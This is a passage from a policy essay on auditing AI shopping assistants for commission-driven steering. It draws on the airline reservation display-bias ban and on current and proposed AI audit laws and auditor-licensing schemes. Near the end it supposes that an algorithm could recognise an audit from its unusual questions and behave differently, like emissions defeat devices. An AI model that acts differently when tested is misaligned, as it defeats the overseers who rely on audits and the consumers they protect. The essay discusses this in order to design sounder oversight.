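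The lawsuit also shows that a company can ask a judge to stop a supervisor it thinks has gone too far. When an American agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for the final version, and a court can strike the rule down. Unlike an auditing firm, a regulator also answers indirectly to voters, who can vote out the politicians who appoint its leaders and set its budget.

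Supporters also want a public body to settle disputes in which honesty and commercial interest are hard to separate. United once announced that it would delete from its system connecting flights that two airlines operated but sold under one airline's code, a practice it called deceptive. United may have been right, but the deletions would also have removed competitors' offers from travel agents' screens. The Board forbade them and reserved for itself the decision about what deceives passengers.

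Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, applies similar reasoning to online shopping in *Rise of the digital regulator* (2017). He questions two assumptions behind the enthusiasm for choice engines: that they police consumer markets effectively, and that they need little government involvement. He compares travel websites to mortgage brokers before the 2008 financial crisis, many of whom earned more by arranging a costlier loan. Governments also run choice engines, such as the American health-insurance exchanges. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, he thinks these public tools need adequate funding, protection against capture, measures of performance and full use of their powers to collect information. An audit office would need the same things.

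*Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) traces the problem to the 1930s, when American lawmakers arranged for third parties to help workers and investors. They guaranteed unions access to workers and placed special duties on investment advisers. Consumers got only a ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced since 1938. That law was designed for dealings between a buyer and a seller, and it sets no higher standard for agents that claim to be on the buyer's side. Van Loo would add one, such as a fiduciary duty, for at least some of them.

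He does not want officials to police every sales trick, because there are too many and he thinks trying would mean treating much of the private sector like a utility. He wants the government only to make sure that consumers can use helpful agents (Amazon, for example, has blocked some AI shopping agents from its site) and that those agents stay loyal. The Shorenstein Center's *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions* (2020) argues more bluntly that, without federal oversight, the dominant digital companies have made their own rules and imposed them on everyone else.

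### How airlines ranked their own flights first

Travel agents in the early 1980s looked up flights on terminals connected to an airline's computer. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit described six such systems, five of them owned by airlines. Measured by revenue, 43% of travel agencies used American's system, Sabre, and 27% used United's, Apollo. The six systems handled 57% of airline ticket sales by value, and few agencies had more than one system.

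Each system also listed other airlines' flights, because an agent had little use for a terminal that showed only one airline. The owner charged those airlines for the listing, and generally charged its closest competitors the most. It also ranked its own flights above theirs.

The court explained one method with a hypothetical. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00 and United has an identical one at 12:25. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to Frontier's flight, ranks it as if it left at 12:30, and puts United's first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so a reasonably alert agent isn't misled about either flight. But each screen had room for only eight flights, and penalties could push a more convenient one onto the next screen, which the agent saw only if she pressed a button. The court thought the advantage would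 seem small, but it was apparently big enough to bring the owners millions of dollars in extra fares.

The penalty resembles the steering weight λ, but is measured in minutes instead of dollars. With a penalty of 20 minutes, Frontier's flight would have ranked as a 12:20 departure and kept first place. A penalty of 30 minutes was enough to reverse the order. A suspicious competitor could in principle have worked out the penalty by comparing many screens with the public timetable.

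### What the ban required, and how the owners responded

Travel agents and the airlines without systems complained to Congress, which asked for an investigation in 1982. The Board announced in September 1983 that it was considering rules, published a formal proposal the following March and issued the final rule on 27 July 1984. The rule took effect that November. It forbade airlines that owned systems from biasing their displays, with an exception for displays of certain foreign airlines, and from charging airlines different prices for a listing. Owners also had to share the data their systems generated, at a reasonable cost. United argued in court that the Board could only bring individual cases, not issue general rules, but lost in 1985.

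The system owners obeyed the ban on price discrimination in a way that hurt some of the airlines it was meant to help. According to GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, United and American each set a single booking fee for all airlines, which more than tripled what some had been paying and lowered what others paid. Republic Airlines, which did not own a system, challenged the ban in court because its charges had gone up.

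It is harder to establish how far the ban reduced steering. GAO concluded that the ban had cut the extra ticket revenue that owners earned from agencies using their systems, but could not say by how much. The main figure from before the ban came from a 1983 analysis for United, which found that an agency with Apollo brought the airline 13% more revenue than one with a competing airline's system. United later argued that about half of this extra revenue was business it would have lost if the agency had chosen the competitor's system. Consultants for eleven rival airlines assumed the ban had removed half of the benefit, while United assumed it had removed all of it. GAO called the adjustments on both sides arbitrary.

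Two years later the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, published its own *Study of Airline Computer Reservation Systems* (1988). It found that the owners were still earning substantial extra revenue, as GAO told Congress that year, and attributed this to a "halo effect", the goodwill between an agency and the airline that supplied its terminal. A rule about screen displays could hardly remove that goodwill. Some display bias may also have survived. GAO's 1986 report mentioned limits on which connecting flights appeared, undue preference for connections on a single airline, and the possibility that owners were loading competitors' fares and schedules incorrectly.

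Some steering also continued in ways that the ban did not cover. Several airlines complained that the systems made the owner's flights easier and more reliable to book, which GAO called "architectural bias". Travel agencies also had a reason to steer passengers, because some airlines paid them bonus commissions known as overrides. The *Report on Travel Agent Commission Overrides*, by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that agencies could buy software that rearranged the display to favour the airlines paying overrides. A passenger could therefore get a biased recommendation even when the system supplied a neutral list. In 1997 the department had to add another rule, *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)*, which required every system to offer at least one display that did not automatically rank same-airline connections above connections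 between two airlines.

The Department of Justice nevertheless concluded that the bans on bias "appear to have achieved their goals without significant enforcement problems or harmful side effects", and advised keeping them because bias would probably return without them. This is the informed opinion of the government's competition lawyers, and nobody seems to have produced a clean before-and-after estimate. It is still better evidence than exists for any other audit of rankings on this scale.

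### Why the government dropped the rules

The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) ended the rules after twenty years. They were originally adopted because airlines owned the systems, but by 2004 every American airline had sold its stake. Airlines were also selling more tickets through their own websites, which made them less dependent on the systems. Most of the rules expired on 31 January 2004. For six more months, the department kept the ban on display bias and also forbade airlines to induce a system to bias its display. It gave the industry this notice because it thought the systems "might well be expected to bias their displays" if the ban ended at once.

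It also saw how bias might return, because a booking system that no airline owns can still sell the top position. An AI shopping assistant carries the same risk if its developer sells no products of its own but takes commissions. In October 2016 the department acted on display bias again (Skift, *New rules could bring unprecedented change to booking flights online*, 2016). This time it prohibited only undisclosed bias, so a booking site could favour an airline if it told customers. The e-book experiment described earlier gives some reason to doubt that such disclosure protects people.

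The Board also had advantages that a supervisor of AI assistants would lack. Its rules covered a handful of systems, and competing airlines could spot a misplaced flight and had a motive to report it. A chatbot gives each user a private answer that may differ the next time she asks, so a kettle manufacturer can't easily discover that an assistant has stopped recommending its kettles. A modern supervisor would therefore depend more on inside access than the Board did.

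### A supervising institution and a person who approves each decision

No official at the Board approved flight listings one by one. Many laws on algorithms rely on a person to review each decision before it takes effect, but the evidence for this kind of check is poor. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some insist that a human keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

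Green found that people perform these tasks badly. They tend to defer to automated advice, and training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. London police officers overseeing a live facial-recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates and widened racial disparities. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. However, staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

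His explanation is that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it outperforms people at some task, then ask those same people to catch its mistakes. The arrangement also shields the wrong parties from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies that made the system all blamed the officers who had used it.

These findings come from courts, police forces and welfare offices, so they apply to shopping only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close when an AI agent finds a product and asks the user to approve it, because the user then oversees a task she wanted to hand over. Even a diligent reviewer would struggle to detect steering, because it often shows only in aggregate data, as it did in Trivago's records.

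Green therefore proposes that institutions, rather than individuals, oversee algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify the decision in a written report, with evidence that the algorithm is accurate, fair and suited to the task. If the agency wants to rely on human reviewers, it would first have to test whether they can do the job, in experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would carry the burden of proof, and Green starts from the assumption that human oversight does not work.

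Green does not discuss consumer algorithms, but applying his proposal to them would change who has to run the difficult tests. OpenAI, for example, would itself have to run the paired tests on ChatGPT and convince a supervisor that payment had not changed the answers. However, Green cites dozens of studies showing that individual overseers fail and much less evidence that councils and agencies judge such reports well. He also concedes that meaningful public participation remains an unsolved problem.

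### What consumer regulators can do about AI shopping agents now

Consumer law already covers much of this conduct, mostly through bans on misleading people. In the United States, the FTC can act against deception if an assistant is presented as offering the best deal while a commission decides the ranking. Under the FTC Act, the agency can demand documents but generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It would be harder to act against a developer that promised nothing specific.

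British law is more explicit. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits unfair commercial practices, and the law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains that these can include how a company designs an AI agent. An agent that offers to buy a £200 coffee machine must give information including the total price and the seller's identity, and the developer may break the law by leaving these out even if nobody suffers harm. Failing to mention that a seller has paid for the recommendation would be misleading if it led an average consumer to a purchase she would not otherwise have made. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide such cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. CMS adds that the CMA could designate some providers of shopping agents as having "strategic market status" and set rules for their conduct.

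CMS is less sure about agents that buy without asking, where it regards the legal position as uncertain and untested. British rules from 2013 require a seller to show key information directly before an online order and to label the order button so that the customer knows she must pay. These rules depend on somebody looking at the button, and nobody does if a user has told an agent to buy any blue T-shirt for between £30 and £40.

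The EU has the widest set of tools, spread over several laws. A 2019 amendment to its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies to sell higher positions in search results without clearly disclosing it, though a court may need to settle whether a chatbot's answer counts as a search result. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to ChatGPT since August, adds independent audits. The Digital Markets Act, aimed at the largest platforms, has already changed how Google presents flights. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on 6 March 2024, Google removed its Google Flights module from its search results and added sections for airlines and flight-comparison sites. Forty years after the American ban, a public authority had again changed a flight ranking that favoured the company that owned it.

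Most proposals for new laws try to fill the gaps in these powers. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher call for compulsory labels showing which sources a shopping agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. Under their proposal, the government would set the audit criterion and outside auditors would verify the labels.

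### Expertise, speed and staff

Critics doubt that officials understand these systems well enough to judge them. *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, an essay on automated financial advisers, argues that regulators are used to assessing human intermediaries and still have to build the capacity to assess software. The stakes are also higher with software, because one flawed program can mislead all of its users in the same way.

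Some audits require much less expertise than others, and the airline case suggests which ones officials can do. GAO and the Department of Justice both failed to determine whether the systems' booking fees were excessive, because nobody could agree on which costs to count. American put its return on Sabre at 18.8%, while its rivals' consultants put it at 65.7%. Justice found that rules meant to reduce the systems' market power had been ineffective and in some cases costly to enforce. The ban on biased displays worked better, probably because officials could compare a screen with a timetable. Running a paired test is more like making that comparison than calculating a fair fee.

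The slowness of public supervision is a more serious problem. Airlines began building their systems in the mid-1970s, and the ban took effect in late 1984, more than two years after the investigation began. Some developers now retrain their models every week. Supporters can reply that the ban outlasted several generations of computers because it required a result, an unbiased display. A rule that payment must not change a recommendation would also still apply after retraining, but the earlier evidence of compliance would be out of date. A supervisor would have to demand new tests after each significant update, and for most updates the developer would probably have to run them.

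Bartholomew and Becher suggest that laws on shopping agents should expire after a set period unless legislators renew them. The airline rules had such an expiry date, which forced the Department of Transportation to review whether they were still needed. It also let the ban on bias lapse when the department itself expected bias to return.

The remaining problem is finding enough people to do the work. The United States has no regulator dedicated to technology, and Public Citizen's *Van Loo Paper Finds CFPB Has Not Pushed Envelope as to Technology* reproduces Van Loo's complaint that separate agencies have had to improvise with little coordination. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2019) considers the remedy of making large companies enforce the rules against others, as American credit card issuers already do when they investigate a disputed charge and withhold the seller's money in the meantime.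 He warns that a badly designed scheme would give companies a great deal of unchecked power.

A small staff can also focus on the most widely used systems. In *Algorithms* (2021), the CMA says it gives more weight to algorithms that operate on a large scale. A team that inspected only ChatGPT, Gemini and a few of their competitors would probably cover most people who ask an AI what to buy. That would take dozens of specialists, but the supervisor would have to compete with the developers to hire them, on salaries that the legislature sets.

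## The case for licensed private auditors

Private firms can pay AI specialists market rates. A government that can't hire enough specialists could therefore require developers to buy audits from private firms, and use its own staff to supervise those firms. The United States already does this for company accounts. An outside accounting firm checks the books of each company listed on a stock exchange, and a public body checks the accounting firms. In 2026 legislators in Illinois and California took the first steps towards a similar system for AI. They were mostly concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and a developer could obey everything they enacted while still steering the choices of all its users.

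### How a regulatory market would work

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. Under their proposal, the government decides what result it wants, and developers must buy regulatory services from private organisations that the government has licensed. Applied to steering, it might work like this:

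1. The government sets the outcome, such as a 1% limit on recommendations that change when a commission moves.
2. Private firms apply for a licence by showing that their methods can tell whether a developer meets that standard.
3. Each developer must hire a licensed firm, but may choose which one.
4. The firms compete on price and method. One might run paired tests inside the assistant, while another traces commissions through the developer's accounts.
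5. The government checks the firms' results and withdraws the licence of any firm that passes assistants it should have failed.

Supporters expect competition to improve audit methods, since a firm with a cheaper test that still satisfies the government would win customers. Without having to satisfy the government, firms would have a reason to compete on how easily they pass their clients.

Checking a firm takes less work than doing its audits. Suppose a firm has passed an assistant, and an official reruns 300 randomly chosen requests with the commission moved. If the true rate of changed recommendations is 1%, she should see about three changes, and if it is 5%, about fifteen. She could investigate the firm whenever she saw seven or more. She would then investigate without good cause about 3% of the time when the true rate was 1%, and would miss a 5% rate less than 1% of the time. (This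 assumes that the assistant gives the same answer when nothing has changed. With one as inconsistent as ChatGPT, she would need many more pairs.)

She can do this because steering happens often enough to count. Catastrophes are too rare for that, so a government would have to judge a firm that certifies safeguards against biological weapons by near misses or by inspecting the firm's methods. Regulatory markets may therefore suit consumer algorithms better than the catastrophic risks that most of the new laws address.

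### Reputation, and when it fails

Private auditors also have their own financial reason to be honest. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) explains the standard argument from financial markets. An auditor works for many clients, and its signature is valuable only because outsiders trust it. If it helps one client cheat, it risks its income from all the others for a single fee. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. The Transparency Coalition, which helped with the state bills, cites the case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor.

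Langenbucher lists several conditions in which this mechanism fails. Outsiders may not be able to tell afterwards that the auditor failed. One client's fees may grow large enough to outweigh the risk to the auditor's reputation, especially if the client also buys consulting. Some auditors may even profit from being known as accommodating.

The first of these conditions is hard to meet in audits of shopping assistants. Andersen's failure became public because Enron went bankrupt. A shopper steered to a slightly worse kettle won't notice, so she has no reason to blame the auditor who approved the assistant. Concern for their reputation would probably do little to discipline auditors here unless somebody else, such as the official with her 300 requests, regularly exposed bad audits.

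Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared how nine audit systems, including those for aircraft safety, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, divide the work between public and private auditors. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, companies' claims were costly to check, information was sensitive, and a few companies dominated the industry. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need inside access. Private firms under public oversight could do the governance and security audits and the tests from outside.

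Their comparison describes how industries arrange audits but does not measure which arrangement works best. For consumer algorithms, some factors favour private firms, because a bad hotel recommendation is much less dangerous than a reactor failure and commission records are trade secrets, not state secrets. Other factors favour a public body, because a few companies dominate AI assistants and a proper paired test needs inside access.

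### Levels of assurance and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for private audits of AI developers. It proposes that commercial and non-profit auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. It argues that companies should not audit themselves, and that governments alone may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do it. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so might benefit from a law requiring audits.

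An audit can mean anything from a few tests to a months-long inspection, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that outsiders know how much to trust the result. An auditor at the lower levels relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, she takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, and at the fourth she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which reflects the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers (those whose models are at most about a year behind the best). They say the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second level. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

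The same scale could describe an audit of OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. At a low level, the auditor might accept OpenAI's list of advertisers and test the version of the model she was given. At the highest level, she could rule out undisclosed payments and a version cleaned up for the audit. That level isn't feasible yet, so no auditor can give complete assurance about a developer determined to hide that it steers answers toward advertisers.

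To deal with frequent retraining, Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. Auditors would inspect slow-changing matters such as company governance periodically and conduct a new review for each major release, while software would monitor fast-changing parts continuously. For a shopping assistant, a new commission contract would be an obvious trigger for a new review.

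They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company prefers. To protect auditors' independence, they propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and audit firms. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

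An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the private auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after Enron, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Brundage and colleagues hope it could change its standards as quickly as a private organisation while keeping the authority of a public one. Langenbucher prefers a European model, the "notified bodies" that governments authorise to certify products such as medical devices, combined with a committee inside each audited company to deal with the auditor.

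*Frontier AI Auditing* only partly covers consumer honesty. Its categories are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. An assistant that harmed users by pursuing the wrong goal would count as unintended behaviour. But a developer that deliberately sets λ at 0.5 gets the behaviour it intended, so the simplest kind of steering could fall outside these categories. Adding a category for it would be easy, because the access, the levels and the oversight body could stay the same.

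### What Illinois requires

American lawmakers have adopted parts of this plan, though no jurisdiction has adopted all of it.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | What the auditor examines | Who faces sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, from 2028 | Management of catastrophic risk | Developer |
| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026 | No | Risks of AI systems in general | Auditor |
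| California AB 1405 | Law since 9 September 2026 | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditor |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Yes, the very largest | Management of catastrophic risk | Developer and auditor |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | By promise only | Internal controls | Nobody, by law |

Illinois was the first state to make such audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need a licence but must show competence, including experience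 of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and list its own staff's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report and send the redacted copy to the state.

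Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's AI safety act, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a required document risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

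Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to set the outcome, but in Illinois the developer largely sets its own. The developer writes a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor checks whether the plan covers the required topics and whether the developer follows it. If an audit of steering worked this way, a developer could choose its own limit on λ and pass by staying under it.

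SB 315 doesn't cover honesty toward consumers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The overpayments in the Trivago case were far below that amount. The act also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but that rule would not apply to a false claim about how advertising affects shopping advice.

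### What California requires

California's two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The first, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can gain or lose the status of "independent verification organization". Applicants must show their expertise and explain which benchmarks and methods they would use. An auditor may charge the developer a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and the auditor must not depend on the developer for its operations or management. Each approved organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

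According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have created a state commission to publish two tiers of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and one for substantially exceeding them. Under the enacted law, the agency instead convenes working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A developer isn't liable merely for failing to meet one of the resulting standards. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider that an audit took place, but the audit doesn't decide the case. The court's ability to consider an audit may be a developer's main reason to commission one.

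The companion law has more force against auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering with the same agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives its text, which bars several conflicts of interest:

- An auditor can't examine a company in which it has a financial or business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.
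- It can't evaluate a system or control that it helped to design or operate.
- It can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had a significant role in whatever the audit covers.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

The last rule is weaker than an earlier version, which banned an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, a member of the auditor's staff could finish an audit clearing an assistant on Friday and start negotiating a job with its developer on Monday. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods would prevent this.

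The auditor gives its report only to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Members of the public, including the auditor's own employees, can report misconduct to the agency. The agency may investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, and remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them.

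Of all these measures, AB 1405 comes closest to addressing honesty towards consumers. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on any subject, and California already prohibits deceptive advertising. If a developer hired a firm to check that its assistant did not mislead Californians about commissions, the firm would probably have to register and follow the conflict-of-interest rules. But the developer doesn't have to hire a firm, and it could keep a bad report to itself. SB 813 is similarly broad. It concerns the risks of AI systems, not only catastrophic ones, and the agency could in principle approve an organisation that specialises in steering.

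Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. According to Transparency Coalition, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

### The federal bill

Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, while California has a register of auditors but no audit requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits and license the auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as H.R. 9925. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a federal Under Secretary would license and oversee verification organisations, which would carry out ongoing assessments of "very large" frontier developers, a category based on revenue and development spending. Developers that broke the law could pay up to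 $1 million per violation per day.

This is the closest any American bill comes to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, praises it for setting one public standard and leaving the methods to competing licensed firms. The government could revoke a licence when a firm's work "does not hold up in the field". But the standard is adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, so the evidence that a firm's work had failed might be a catastrophe. The Secretary of Commerce could act earlier in an emergency, by suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

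The bill would not cover steering, but it could affect whether states can regulate it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk. According to the tracking service BillTrack50, it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but let states keep their consumer-protection powers. Illinois's audits would probably end. A state could perhaps still use its consumer-protection powers to require audits of shopping assistants, although developers might argue in court that the federal ban covers any mandatory AI audit.

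Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September 2026 as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Transparency Coalition's overview of 28 October still treated federal audit rules as a future matter. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill.

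### Voluntary promises

Developers have also agreed to outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting third-party evaluators who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. On 29 September President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

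Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Neither promise addresses whether commissions affect recommendations. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI would be well placed to run a paired test on ChatGPT's ads, but under a voluntary arrangement she could do so only if the company let her.

### Whether enough competent auditors exist

Critics say governments are licensing a profession that hardly exists. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the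 bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and predicted that a registry without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal.

Supporters reply that demand has to come first, because firms have little reason to train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois gave the industry about 18 months' notice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialists could form consortia or work as subcontractors when no single firm has all the skills. Established accounting firms are also entering the market, and Langenbucher cites a report that PwC is furthest along. In a steering audit, these firms might do well at tracing commission payments through a company's books, which is ordinary accounting work, but designing a paired test falls outside that work.

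The Chamber's worry about standards seems well founded for consumer algorithms. Two licensed firms could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant because of a mistake like the judge model's text limit, which nearly misled Maier and colleagues. Publishing each evaluation's working code would help, but firms that compete on their methods have a commercial reason to keep them secret. AB 1405 lets an auditor withhold trade secrets from the procedures it files, and SB 813 requires only summaries. Langenbucher would make auditors disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue a compact certificate or score for each system. That might help outsiders compare firms, but it would not have revealed the text limit.

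Competition among auditors may also be weaker than the theory assumes, because there are few large developers to compete for. If only five companies needed an audit, an auditor that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible clients. Extending audits to hotel-comparison sites, price-comparison services and shopping agents would create many more clients, but it would also require many more auditors.

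### The burden on small developers

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $200,000 audit would take 0.04% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20% at one earning $1 million. Requiring every developer to be audited might therefore protect large developers from new competitors.

To keep the cost of audits down, the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act exempt smaller companies. Illinois also divides the cost of administering its law among large frontier developers only. Those thresholds would work badly for algorithms that steer consumers, because a company can rank hotels for millions of people without training a frontier model. A law on consumer honesty would need a different threshold, perhaps the number of users or the value of the purchases that an algorithm influences. Random audits of smaller companies, paid for by an industry-wide levy,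 would also keep the cost down.

### Assurance in name only

An audit can also do harm if it persuades people to trust a system that nobody has properly checked. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that frontier AI auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. AB 1405 requires auditors to show their state registration number on all advertising for covered audits. Customers could mistake that number for official approval, although registering mainly requires contact details, a description of the firm's services and procedures, and a fee. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but few customers will look there.

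The scope of an audit is just as easy to misunderstand. From 2028 the developer of a widely used assistant could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor examines it every year. Many users would probably assume the audit covered the advice they receive, even though the auditor had looked only at catastrophic risk.

Supporters see these as reasons to build the rest of the system. Standard report formats and assurance levels would make it harder to pass off a weak audit as a strong one, and a body that audits the auditors could revoke the accreditation of firms that sell meaningless certificates. California's agency can already adopt further professional standards for registered auditors, so it could require them to state plainly on any public certificate what they examined and left out.

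## The case for auditing algorithms with algorithms

A firm that tests a shopping assistant once a year can say little about versions released between tests. Software could test each new version on the day of its release and keep testing afterwards, because it can send more requests in an hour than a person could in a month. It can also put the same questions to two competing assistants, score the answers by the same rule, and repeat the test if a developer disputes the result. The program has no financial or career interest in the result, although the people who run it may.

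### From oversight programs to automated auditors

*Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) divides AI programs into operational programs, which do a job such as driving a car or approving a loan, and oversight programs, which check them. Amitai Etzioni was a sociologist, and his son Oren, a computer scientist, had helped found Farecast, a company that predicted air fares. They argued that human inspectors could not supervise learning systems unaided, because such systems keep changing after their release and nobody can trace all the steps behind a decision. For example, if a court found that a bank's software had discriminated against black applicants, it might still need to know whether the bank had told its programmers to use race or the software had learned to do so from the data. The Etzionis thought the court would need another program to find out.

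The Etzionis suggested, for example, that an auditing program could check whether financial-planning software steers users to investments in which its makers have an interest, or whether search results favour the search company's advertisers. They expected such programs to need a tiny fraction of the time and money that human inspectors would. They also thought the programs would be much less likely to violate a company's intellectual property or its customers' privacy, because the programs have no interests of their own. These were predictions, since most of the programs they described did not yet exist.

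One objection is that the auditor would have to be cleverer than the system it audits. The Etzionis' *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, in Communications of the ACM, answers with the example of a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. This answer works well for steering, where an algorithm recommends a product because it earns a commission. A program needs no knowledge of kettles to switch a commission from one kettle to another and record whether the recommendation changes.

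*Society-in-the-Loop* gives another reason to test algorithms continuously. Some carmakers installed "defeat devices" that let cars pass official emissions tests but pollute more on the road. An algorithm might likewise detect an audit from its unusual mix of questions, so a clean result on the day of certification isn't enough. The essay describes hypothetical software that measures a news feed's bias in real time and raises an alarm when it passes a set level. A similar tool for shopping would monitor real recommendations, which would require the developer's cooperation or a legal right to the data.

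### What current tools find and miss

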